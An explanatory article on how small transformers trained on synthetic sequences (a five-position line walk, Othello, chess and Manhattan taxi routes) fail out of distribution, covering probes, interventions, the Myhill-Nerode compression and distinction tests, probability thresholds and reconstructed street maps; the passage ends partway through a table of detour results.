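# Out-of-distribution failures in transformers trained on synthetic sequences

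## Sequence models trained on data from a known process

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The best-known transformers are large language models, which learn from text. Researchers also train much smaller transformers from scratch on artificial sequences, such as the moves of Othello or chess games, walks on a grid, turn-by-turn routes through a city, and simulated orbits of planets. The researcher knows the generating process, meaning the rules that every sequence obeys and the procedure that sampled the training sequences. Many of these models predict almost perfectly on ordinary input but make predictions that break the rules on input that is legal but unusual, or help little with a new task that depends on the same rules. Researchers disagree about how much these failures reveal about what a model has learned.

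Artificial data is useful because experimenters can check a model's predictions against known answers. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) argued for using chess. The complexity of natural language makes it hard to measure how well a model tracks the situation behind a text, whereas a short program can replay a chess game and list where every piece stands. This hidden situation, which results from the sequence so far and determines what may legally follow, is called the state. Because experimenters know the state after every move, they can count a prediction as a mistake only when it is illegal, even if it differs from the move the players made. They can also find out why it is illegal, for example because that kind of piece moves differently or another piece is in the way.

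### Next-token prediction

A model of this kind takes a sequence $s$ of symbols, called tokens, and returns a probability $m(a \mid s)$ for every token $a$ in a fixed, finite alphabet. At each position in a training sequence, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower $-\log m(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the sequence so far and $a$ is the token that actually comes next. The network receives no other information during training, such as a list of rules, a picture of the board, or a label for the state.

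When several continuations are equally likely, the best possible model gives them equal probability, so the share of tokens it guesses exactly is a poor measure of success. A better measure is whether the tokens it predicts are legal. Training pushes the probability of illegal tokens towards zero, but they never reach it because the last step of the network gives every token a positive probability. Experimenters therefore look only at the most probable token or set a probability threshold. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts a token as allowed by the model if its probability exceeds 0.01.

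### A walker on a line of five positions

In the same work, Vafa and colleagues study generating processes that are deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, a finite alphabet of tokens $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that takes a state and a token and returns the next state. To handle illegal moves, they add a reject state that every illegal token leads to and no token leads out of. All other states are accepting, so a sequence is legal exactly when it never enters the reject state.

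A very small automaton will serve as the running example. It comes from a second paper by an overlapping group, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. A walker stands on a line of five positions and starts at position 1. The tokens are left, stay and right, and stepping off either end is illegal. The whole transition function fits in a table:

| Current position | left | stay | right |
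|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | illegal |

The sequence right, right, stay, left, right, right, right takes the walker from 1 to 2 to 3, keeps it at 3 for one step, returns it to 2, and then moves it through 3 and 4 to 5. The next token may be left or stay. Another right would make the sequence illegal, whatever tokens followed.

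Different sequences often lead to the same state. The walker is at position 2 after both "right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right", so the same continuations are legal after either sequence. Different states can also have the same legal next tokens, as positions 2, 3 and 4 do. Telling 3 from 4 requires looking two tokens ahead, because "right, right" is legal from 3 but not from 4.

Here, a world model is an internal representation of the state and of how moves change it. On the line, this would be something inside the network that differs between the five positions and changes correctly with each token. The network need not compute the position step by step. It can count, because after any legal sequence the position equals 1 plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. This depends on moves past the ends of the line being illegal. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers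 Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study a line on which every move is legal and the token means "move left if possible", so a walker at the wall stays put. Counting fails there, since "left, right" from position 1 ends at 2, while the count gives 1.

### Othello as a sequence of at most 60 tokens

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over all the enclosed discs. A player without a legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

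*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) turns an Othello game into tokens by recording only the square of each new disc. The four central squares are filled from the start, which leaves 60 possible tokens, and no square is played twice, so a game has at most 60 tokens. Colours, flips and passes are not recorded. For example, if a game opens with E3, D3, Black's disc on E3 turns over the white disc on E4, and White's disc on D3 turns over the black disc on D4. Neither E4 nor D4 appears in the sequence, yet the colour of each affects which moves are legal next. The state consists of the contents of all 64 squares and whose turn it is. There are up to about $10^{28}$ legal positions, so Othello is also a finite automaton, although its table is too large to write out.

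Li and colleagues prepared two training sets for their transformer, Othello-GPT. One consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. The other came from about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which they held back for validation. The first set is random-play data, meaning sequences sampled from legal moves without any goal. The walks on the line that Vafa and colleagues generated by choosing uniformly among the legal tokens are also random-play data. The championship games are purposeful data, as are shortest routes through a city. Purposeful data can leave out most of the sequences the rules permit, even when it reflects great skill.

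### Layers, probes and interventions

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a running sum, the residual stream: each layer takes the current list of numbers at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one. Later positions are out of reach, since otherwise the network could copy the answer during training. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each position by itself. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and leaving the position implicit,

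$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}.$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the final list into one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The number of layers is the same for every input length, which limits how a transformer can track a state. A person tracking a position on a line with a finger would update it once per token. Liu and colleagues point out that a transformer doing the same, with one transition per layer, would need as many layers as there are tokens. An 8-layer model that gives the right position after 100 tokens must therefore use another method.

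A probe is a small classifier trained to read the state from the network's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its prediction. For the line, the researcher would run many walks through the finished model, record the activations $h$ after each token together with the walker's true position, and fit a function such as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ that outputs the position. Accuracy on fresh walks then shows whether the activations contain the position in a readable form, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that a probe can pick up leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A powerful probe may also compute the state itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises this objection in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, where she argues that a strong enough nonlinear probe could work out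 the board even if the activations held only a compressed list of past moves. Many researchers prefer linear probes for this reason, but the same problem arises with them on the line. The position is a linear function of the numbers of lefts and rights, so a linear probe would succeed on a network that stored only the two counts. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because a network can store information in a form that no linear probe can extract.

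Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by editing the activations mid-computation and checking whether the predictions change as the edited state requires. Li and colleagues picked one square of an Othello board and used gradient descent to shift the activations until the probe classified the square's contents differently. They repeated the edit in every later layer, because information from unedited positions would otherwise flow back in, and then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On the line, an edit that turns position 3 into position 5 should make the probability of "right" collapse. An edit from 3 to 4 can't be tested by looking only at which next tokens are legal, since both positions allow the same ones. Interventions also need controls, because almost any damage to the activations changes the output. *World Modeling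 in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) compares its edits with edits of the same size in random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about what a network represents on six levels. Readability is on the lower two levels, a causal role is on the fifth, and the sixth requires an account that correctly predicts new behaviour.

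In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "the walker is at position 4". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any further features get directions that overlap with others, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of the others, which is called interference. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others 0, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative readings to zero restores the correct values. If all three have the value 1, they cancel out and the activations are the same as if no feature were present. Superposition therefore works only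 while the features seldom occur together, and unfamiliar input can bring them together more often. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns of a transformer trained on taxi routes largely to interference.

### How a test can depart from the training data

Input is out of distribution if it is legal under the rules but of a kind that the training data never or almost never contained. A sequence can be new without being out of distribution. The training set for the line holds 10 million tokens, or 100,000 walks of 100 tokens each, while the rules allow more than $10^{43}$ walks of that length. Practically every new walk from the same sampler is therefore absent from the training set but still ordinary input. The same is true of the 3.8 million random games that Li and colleagues kept for validation. Success on them is evidence against memorisation, but little evidence of how the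 model would handle unusual games.

The probability of an individual sequence is also not enough to determine whether it is out of distribution. A walk of 100 "stay" tokens has probability $2^{-100}$, about $10^{-30}$, which is far higher than the roughly $10^{-42}$ of a typical random walk. Yet the sampler will almost never produce the motionless walk or anything like it, because few walks resemble it, while typical walks are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability. An experimenter therefore has to specify in what respect an input is unusual. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) used a strict criterion, removing certain types of board from the training data, about 2.5 million out of some 528 million, so that these types had probability zero. Beckmann and colleagues instead compared how often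 certain states occur. States at least 60 moves into a taxi ride and still at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides, against 5.4% in one widely cited test of the model.

Legal but improbable moves can produce sequences that are rare in the training data. If every training walk on the line headed straight for position 5, the data would never include "left" at position 3, even though that move is legal. In data from random play, only long patterns of moves can be rare. In their 2024 taxi experiments, Vafa and colleagues forced detours on the model by replacing its chosen turn, with a set probability, with another legal one. In the harsher version, they used the legal turn that the model ranked last.

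A test can also keep the states and rules the same but use longer sequences than the training did, such as walks of 200 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the transformers they trained generalised poorly to unseen lengths. Sometimes a model fails on longer sequences because its encodings for later positions were never trained. The taxi models trained only on sequences of fewer than 100 directions, so a failure beyond that length is weak evidence about how well they learned the street map. This problem cannot arise in Othello, because no game exceeds 60 tokens.

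Testing a model on starting positions that never occurred in training requires an input format that can express them. A bare list of moves cannot, because it always begins from the same start. Mészáros and colleagues gave their chess model a description of the board, which allowed them to test it on the 959 non-standard openings of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and on boards they had removed from the training data, such as those with three white queens. A new starting position is not always a new state. On the line, a walker who starts at position 4 is in a state that the training walks visited constantly, whereas a board with three white queens never appeared in training.

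A test could instead change the rules, for example by adding a sixth position to the line or joining its ends into a ring. In Horde, another variant that Mészáros and colleagues used, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. The original rules do not cover such input, so it is not strictly out of distribution in the sense above. A model that had learned the original rules perfectly could fail by continuing to apply them, so failure is evidence about adaptability more than about what the model learned.

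Finally, researchers can keep the same kind of sequences and change the question. They might take a model that predicts the walker's next token, train it briefly on a few examples of whether the walker stands on an even position, and test it on other walks. Vafa and colleagues did this with Othello in their 2025 paper, where one of the questions was which colour had more discs on the board. The board state determines the answer, but next-token training never required the model to give it.

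A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a network that tracked the walker by counting left and right moves from position 1 would handle any sequence of legal moves, however improbable, but would fail immediately if the walk began at position 4. Similarly, the taxi model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for nearly all origin-destination pairs missing from its training data, but for almost none once the experimenters replaced one turn in ten.

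## Legal next moves and whole continuations as tests of learned rules

Experimenters can test whether a model has learned the rules by looking only at its predictions. A weak test checks whether the most probable next token is legal. A much stronger test checks whether, after every legal sequence, the model allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow, however long they are. Many models almost always predict a legal token but still allow the wrong continuations.

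### The legal-move test

The legal-move test measures the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is a legal next token. Toshniwal and colleagues used it in chess, writing each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. They gave the model the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game, followed by the starting square of a piece that could move, and checked whether the piece could legally move to the predicted square. Their main model, trained on 200,000 games, predicted a legal square in 97.7% of 1,000 prompts when the piece was the one the player moved next, and in 91.9% when it was another piece.

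They also computed a stricter score, R-Precision. If five squares are legal, it is the share of the model's five highest-ranked squares that are legal. The model scored only 85.6% and 83.8%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, in which people play with a purpose and so provide little evidence about legal moves that nobody would want to make.

Li and colleagues applied the test to Othello, at every step of every held-out game. The top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the model trained on random play, 5.17% for the model trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, yet the model's error rate on games that began with C5 was only 0.02%.

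### Why exactly correct next tokens are enough

The set $L^W(q)$ contains all legal continuations, of any length, from state $q$. The set $L^m(s)$ contains the continuations that the model allows after sequence $s$, meaning that it allows each token given all the tokens before it. The model recovers the automaton if $L^m(s) = L^W(q)$ for every legal sequence $s$, where $q$ is the state that $s$ leads to. Vafa and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds if and only if, after every legal sequence, the model allows every legal next token and no illegal one.

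If the two sets of continuations are equal, the sets of next tokens are also equal, because the next tokens are the continuations of length one.

For the other direction, suppose the model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence. Take a legal sequence $s$ and any continuation $a_1 a_2 \ldots a_k$. If the whole continuation is legal, each token in it follows a legal sequence, so the model allows every token and the continuation is in $L^m(s)$. If the continuation is illegal, let $a_j$ be its first illegal token. The sequence before $a_j$ is legal, so by assumption the model does not allow $a_j$, and the continuation is not in $L^m(s)$. The proof has to use the first illegal token because the assumption doesn't cover predictions after illegal sequences.

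Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, prove that a learner who sees legal sequences, and is also told at every step whether the sequence could end there and which tokens could come next, has enough information to identify the smallest automaton for the language. The sequences alone are not enough. In their example, the target language consists of strings of ones, and no legal sequence can rule out an automaton that accepts every string of ones and zeros.

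Nothing in a transformer's training sequences marks a token as impossible. A token that never follows a state in a million visits is probably illegal, but its absence doesn't prove it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold to argue that samples can never guarantee that a model matches the rules exactly. They therefore test only for soundness, which means that the model never predicts an illegal move after any legal sequence.

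### Nearly perfect scores without any tracking

The proposition has no approximate version: a model whose next-token predictions are almost always right need not be close to recovering the automaton.

On the five-position line, "stay" is legal everywhere. A model that gives "stay" nearly all the probability after every sequence scores 100% on the legal-move test, even though its output does not depend on its input. Its R-Precision falls below 100% only at one end of the line. If "left" is always its second choice, it scores 50% at position 1, where the legal tokens are "stay" and "right", and 100% at the other four positions, for an average of 90%.

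Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a constant model looks good even though the number of possible states is enormous. In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with $n$ rows and 7 columns. A column is a legal move until it holds $n$ discs, and play continues until the grid is full, whether or not anyone has made four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 after any sequence contains no information about the state, but every move it picks is legal as long as no column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are $1001^7$ states, and $1000^7$ of them, or 99.3%, have no full column.

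The two constant models succeed because many different states have the same legal next tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which tests another training objective on the taxi data, also calls next-token accuracy "a limited diagnostic".

### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

An experimenter has to look more than one token ahead to separate states that allow the same next tokens. Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when this relation sorts all sequences into finitely many classes, a result now called the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains. For any two different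 states of that automaton, some continuation is therefore legal from one and illegal from the other, so looking far enough ahead can always separate them.

The line has six classes. One contains all illegal sequences, and each of the other five contains the legal sequences that end at a particular position. The theorem defines states entirely by what may follow them, so an experimenter can check for them in a model's predictions without examining the network's internals.

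Positions 2 and 3 allow the same three next tokens. The continuation "left, left" separates them, because a walker starting at 3 reaches 1, but one starting at 2 goes off the end. Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill-Nerode interior of a pair of states as the set of continuations that are legal from both. The Myhill-Nerode boundary from $q_1$ to $q_2$ contains the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last token. The boundary depends on the order of the states. Its shortest member is "left, left" from 3 to 2 and "right, right, right" from 2 to 3.

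Even on the line, the boundary from 3 to 2 has infinitely many members, because the walker can wait or wander before taking the step that is legal from only one of the two starting positions. The boundary has one member of length 2, two of length 3 ("left, stay, left" and "stay, left, left"), five of length 4 and twelve of length 5. The interior can be far larger. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards whose boundary begins at length 4 and extends to length 30. About $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of length 29 are legal from both boards, so they can't be used to tell the boards apart.

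### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues compare the true boundary between two states with the boundary in the model's predictions. The model's boundary from $s_1$ to $s_2$ contains the shortest continuations that the model allows after sequence $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Boundary recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Boundary precision is the share of continuations in the model's boundary that are legal from the first state but illegal from the second. Neither score rises just because the interior is large. The constant Connect-4 model has a recall of 0 for every pair of different states.

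An invented model of the line shows how the scores work. Suppose a network stores a number, starting at 1, and allows the tokens that are legal at that position. It adds 1 for "right" and subtracts 1 for "left", as it should, but it sets the number to 3 whenever it reads "stay". Here are six sequences of three tokens:

| Sequence | True position | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| right, left, right | 2 | 2 |
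| right, right, left | 2 | 2 |
| stay, right, stay | 2 | 3 |
| right, stay, stay | 2 | 3 |
| stay, stay, right | 2 | 4 |
| right, right, stay | 3 | 3 |

After each of the six sequences, the model allows all three tokens, and all three are legal, so no next-token test on these sequences would find a fault. The proposition implies that the model must get next tokens wrong somewhere, and it does after a single "stay" from the start, where it allows the illegal move "left" at position 1.

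The distinction test uses pairs of sequences that lead to different states. For example, "right, right, stay" leads to 3, and "right, left, right" leads to 2. For continuations of up to three tokens, the true boundary from 3 to 2 is "left, left", "left, stay, left" and "stay, left, left". The model distinguishes the two states only on "left, left", because any "stay" sets both stored numbers to 3, so its recall is 1/3. Its own boundary contains only "left, left", which is correct, so its precision is 1.

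If "stay, stay, right" replaces the second sequence, the true positions are still 3 and 2, but the stored numbers are 3 and 4. After both sequences, the model allows all three continuations in the true boundary, so its recall is 0. Its own boundary contains only "right, right", which is legal from both true positions, so its precision is also 0. Averaged over the two pairs, recall is 1/6 and precision is 1/2.

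The compression test uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary for each pair is empty, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The first five sequences in the table are all the legal three-token sequences that lead to position 2, and they form ten pairs. Two of these pairs have matching stored numbers, so the compression score is 0.2.

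One of the two pairs that pass is "stay, right, stay" with "right, stay, stay". The stored number is wrong in the same way after both. Compression compares the model with itself, so a model that always allows the same tokens gets a perfect score. Beckmann and colleagues measured a small taxi model after 200 training steps, when only 1.8% of its rides kept to real streets, and its compression score was 0.404. After 300,000 steps, 95% of its rides kept to real streets and the score was 0.484. A compression score therefore means little without a distinction score or other evidence that the model can do the task.

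For real models, the boundaries are too large to compute, so Vafa and colleagues estimate them by sampling. In the taxi experiments, a state is a current intersection and a destination. To test compression, they draw a random state and two routes of equal length that reach it. They then sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route and check whether the model allows each of their tokens after the second. The pair fails if the model disallows even one token, so more samples can only lower the score. To test distinction, they take all true continuations of up to five tokens and again sample 30 from the model. They also draw the pairs of different states at random, so the two intersections in a pair are usually far apart in Manhattan, and a high distinction score is weaker evidence about neighbouring intersections.

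### The probability threshold

All of these definitions depend on what it means for a model to allow a token. A threshold is necessary because softmax never returns zero. Training also gives the network a reason to keep some probability on every token, since the loss grows without limit if a token occurs to which the model gave almost none. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, therefore describe a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution $P^*$ and a nearly uniform one, $Q$:

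$$m(a \mid s) = \lambda P^*(a \mid s) + (1-\lambda)\, Q(a \mid s).$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$ and a uniform $Q$, a model of random walks on the line would give the illegal "left" at position 1 a probability of 0.0033 and each of the two legal tokens 0.498. Any threshold between those values, including the 0.01 that Vafa and colleagues chose, would separate the legal tokens from the illegal one.

A threshold is certain to exclude every illegal token if the model doesn't underestimate any legal token by too much. Suppose the model never gives a legal token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. The true probabilities of the legal tokens add up to 1, so the model gives them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for illegal tokens, and any threshold at or above this value excludes them all. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove this for language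 models in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. For a threshold of 0.01, the guarantee requires that the model underestimate no legal token by more than about 1%. This condition is demanding, but a threshold may work without it. The paper also points out that when a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can exclude the bad token and keep the good one.

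A threshold can also exclude legal tokens. Hewitt and colleagues note that thousands of words can follow "The", and a fixed threshold would have to be impractically small to keep them all. Uniformly random Othello play avoids this problem because there are only 60 tokens, so each legal move has a probability of at least 1/60, or about 0.017. When players are trying to win, however, a legal move may be so bad that nobody makes it. A perfect predictor of expert play would give that move almost no probability, and the test would count it as one the model does not allow. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where a model trained on strong games does not learn to separate illegal moves from bad ones. Low distinction recall after such training can therefore occur because the model predicts the players' moves accurately.

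Balogh and Jelasity also object that the threshold is "ad hoc" and that results are sensitive to it. Vafa and colleagues had tested this by repeating their measurements with other values. These are the scores of the taxi model trained on random walks, with standard errors of up to 0.06:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
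| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold the model allows almost everything, so its outputs are consistent but distinguish almost nothing, much like those of the constant Connect-4 model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of their models coherent, which is true in that no row of the table is perfect, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises compression from 0.46 to 0.79 and barely reduces distinction, so a reader who saw only the 0.0001 row would think much better of the model. The conclusion is more secure for the models trained on shortest routes, with or without simulated traffic, because their distinction precision and recall stay below 0.5 at all four thresholds.

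Vafa and colleagues also tried rules without a fixed threshold. When they kept the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability exceeded 0.999, the random-walk model scored 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both distinction measures. When they kept a fixed number of top-ranked tokens, between one and four, compression ranged from 0.21 to 0.64. However, a fixed number is a poor fit for a street map because intersections have different numbers of exits.

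Part of the sensitivity comes from turning probabilities into a yes or no. A token with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another counts as a disagreement, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.02 does not. *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, by Laufer and Kleinberg, proposes a graded version in which a model must meet two conditions to match an automaton. After sequences that lead to the same state, its predictions must differ by at most a set amount. After sequences that lead to different states, the probabilities it gives to the continuations that the automaton treats differently must differ by at least a set amount. An experimenter still has to choose the two amounts, but a tiny change in one token's probability no longer decides the result.

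### What predictions leave open

One wrong continuation proves that a model has not recovered the rules, but a perfect score on a sampled test does not prove that it has, because the test covers only some of the legal sequences. A good score also doesn't show how the network makes its predictions. For example, when the sequences are left and right moves along a line, a network that counts lefts and rights and one that updates a position after each move would both score perfectly.

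Failures are also hard to interpret, especially in the compression test. A pair of taxi routes passes only if every token in 30 continuations clears the threshold, which comes to 2,400 tokens at 80 per continuation. If the model failed independently on one token in a thousand, the chance of passing would be $0.999^{2400}$, or about 9%. Real errors cluster in certain rides, so the chance of passing is higher than that, but a model with a low compression score can still have a low error rate per token.

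Vafa and colleagues' compression test compares a model's predictions after two routes to the same intersection. Their random-walk model scored 100% when they compared only the next token and 50% when they compared full continuations. They take this as a reason to look further ahead, since longer continuations can expose differences that the next token hides. On their reading, the network treats the two routes as leading to different places. The network could instead have the right place after both routes and make its mistakes later in the continuation. The predictions fit both explanations. Beckmann and colleagues, who argue more generally that behaviour does not determine the mechanism behind it, looked inside the network to find out which explanation was right. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes identified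 the correct shared intersection.

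## Street maps and Othello boards: results of the continuation tests

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied the compression and distinction tests to five transformers, three trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and two on Othello games. All five usually predicted a legal next token. Only the one trained on random Othello games came close to a perfect score on both tests.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

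Vafa and colleagues started with the pickup and drop-off points of 15 million taxi rides from early 2014, released by the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission. They kept the rides within Manhattan and matched each point to the nearest intersection on a digital street map. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a one-way link between neighbouring intersections, so a two-way street counts twice. Each street is labelled with one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits with the same label. An intersection has 2.15 exits on average, so a direction picked at random would be legal about 27% of the time.

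The records don't include the taxis' routes, so Vafa and colleagues generated routes in three ways. For the first training set, they computed the shortest route for every ride. For the second, they simulated traffic by adding a random amount to the length of every street, on average as much as the street's own length, and recomputed the shortest routes under 50 sets of altered lengths. For the third, they ignored the rides and generated random walks. Each walk starts at a random intersection, takes a random exit at every step, and stops after a random number of steps between 3 and 100.

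Every sequence lists the origin, the destination, the directions and an end token. In a random walk, the destination is where the walk stopped. A state combines the current intersection with a destination, so there are about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small transformer with 12 layers and a large one with 48 layers on each set, then analysed whichever predicted held-out routes better:

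| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Parameters of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million |
| Noisy shortest routes | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

The three models therefore differ in more than the kind of route they learned from.

### Good directions, inconsistent continuations

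No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and the test data. When the models always took their top prediction on test pairs, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal from start to finish. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases. For the model trained on noisy routes, 94% of routes were the shortest under one of the simulated traffic patterns.

These results rule out recall of whole routes, but a new route can still contain shorter routes from the training data. If the shortest route from A to D passes through B, the part after B is the shortest route from B to D, which may well be in that data.

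The continuation tests gave a much less favourable picture, especially for the two models trained on shortest routes:

| Training set | Legal top prediction | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
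| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 1.00 scores for legal predictions are rounded, and no model was perfect. The linear probe reads the current intersection from the last layer. The random-walk model almost always distinguished different states, but for half the states in the compression test, it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same state.

Part of the gap between the probe and compression scores may come from differences in the input. Vafa and colleagues measured probe accuracy on ordinary test routes. For the compression and distinction tests, they chose a state at random and generated routes to it by walking randomly backwards from its intersection. These routes wander, so a training set of shortest routes contains almost nothing like them. The low scores of the two shortest-route models are therefore evidence about how they handle unfamiliar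 input. Their low distinction recall may also be partly due to predicting purposeful routes accurately, as with expert games.

Vafa and colleagues also looked for intersections where compression was worst. In the shortest-route model, the compression score fell as the number of two-way streets at an intersection rose. They don't explain why, but one possibility is that more exits give the model more chances to allow a turn after one route to the intersection and not after another.

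### Drawing the street map that the routes imply

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues drew a map on which a model's routes would be legal. They picked 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and sampled one route from the model for each. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections in their real positions and no streets. It then follows each route turn by turn:

1. If the map already has a street in the required direction, the algorithm follows it.
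2. If the map has no such street but Manhattan does, the algorithm adds the real street.
3. If Manhattan has none either, the algorithm invents a street. It chooses the endpoint from which it can follow the most of the remaining turns.

This procedure favours the model in several ways. The intersections are correct from the start, a fully legal route can add only real streets, and every invented street is the one that best fits the rest of the route. The algorithm also allows each intersection only one exit per direction and at most four in all, the true maximum in Manhattan, and limits each invented street to half a mile. Vafa and colleagues also tried limits of eight exits and one mile. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes under the strictest limits and 1,323 under the loosest.

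Even so, the random-walk model's map looks little like Manhattan. It contains streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled northwest that leaves its intersection facing east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The maps for the other two models also contain many false streets.

A model with a perfect map that occasionally output a wrong token would also distort the reconstructed map, so Vafa and colleagues added a control. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid. The researchers took its valid routes and, in a random 20% of them, changed the direction of one street to a random one. The map the algorithm reconstructed from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one it reconstructed from the model's own routes. The researchers concluded that "a few transcription errors" could not explain the result.

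The control has the same share of invalid routes as the model's output, but its errors are of a different kind. Suppose a legal route goes north, north, east, and the control changes the second "north" to "southwest". If no street leads southwest from there, the algorithm has to add one. It can draw a one-block street to the intersection that the original route reached next, because all the later turns are legal from that point. If a network had lost track of its position, the turns after its mistake would fit some other intersection, perhaps far away, and the algorithm would add a street leading there. The control therefore makes isolated wrong tokens an unlikely explanation, but it does not test whether the network had an accurate map and lost track of its position on it.

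The choice of random pairs also matters because their origins and destinations are far apart. Beckmann and colleagues later measured a median distance of 32 moves, against 9 in the random-walk training data. Only 65% to 80% of the three models' routes between these pairs were valid. Vafa and colleagues therefore drew a second series of maps from pairs chosen as in training, for which more than 95% of routes were valid, and these maps also had false streets. However, they used 50,000 routes for each map, so even a 1% error rate would supply 500 invalid routes, and the algorithm doesn't remove a false street once it has added it. The number of false streets therefore depends on the number of routes sampled as well as the model's error rate.

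### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models could recover from turns they had not chosen. Each model started from an origin and a destination in the test set and took its top prediction at every step, except where the experimenters forced a random or adversarial detour (the legal turn it ranked last). They always left some way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. These are the shares of routes that remained valid:

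| Training set and kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
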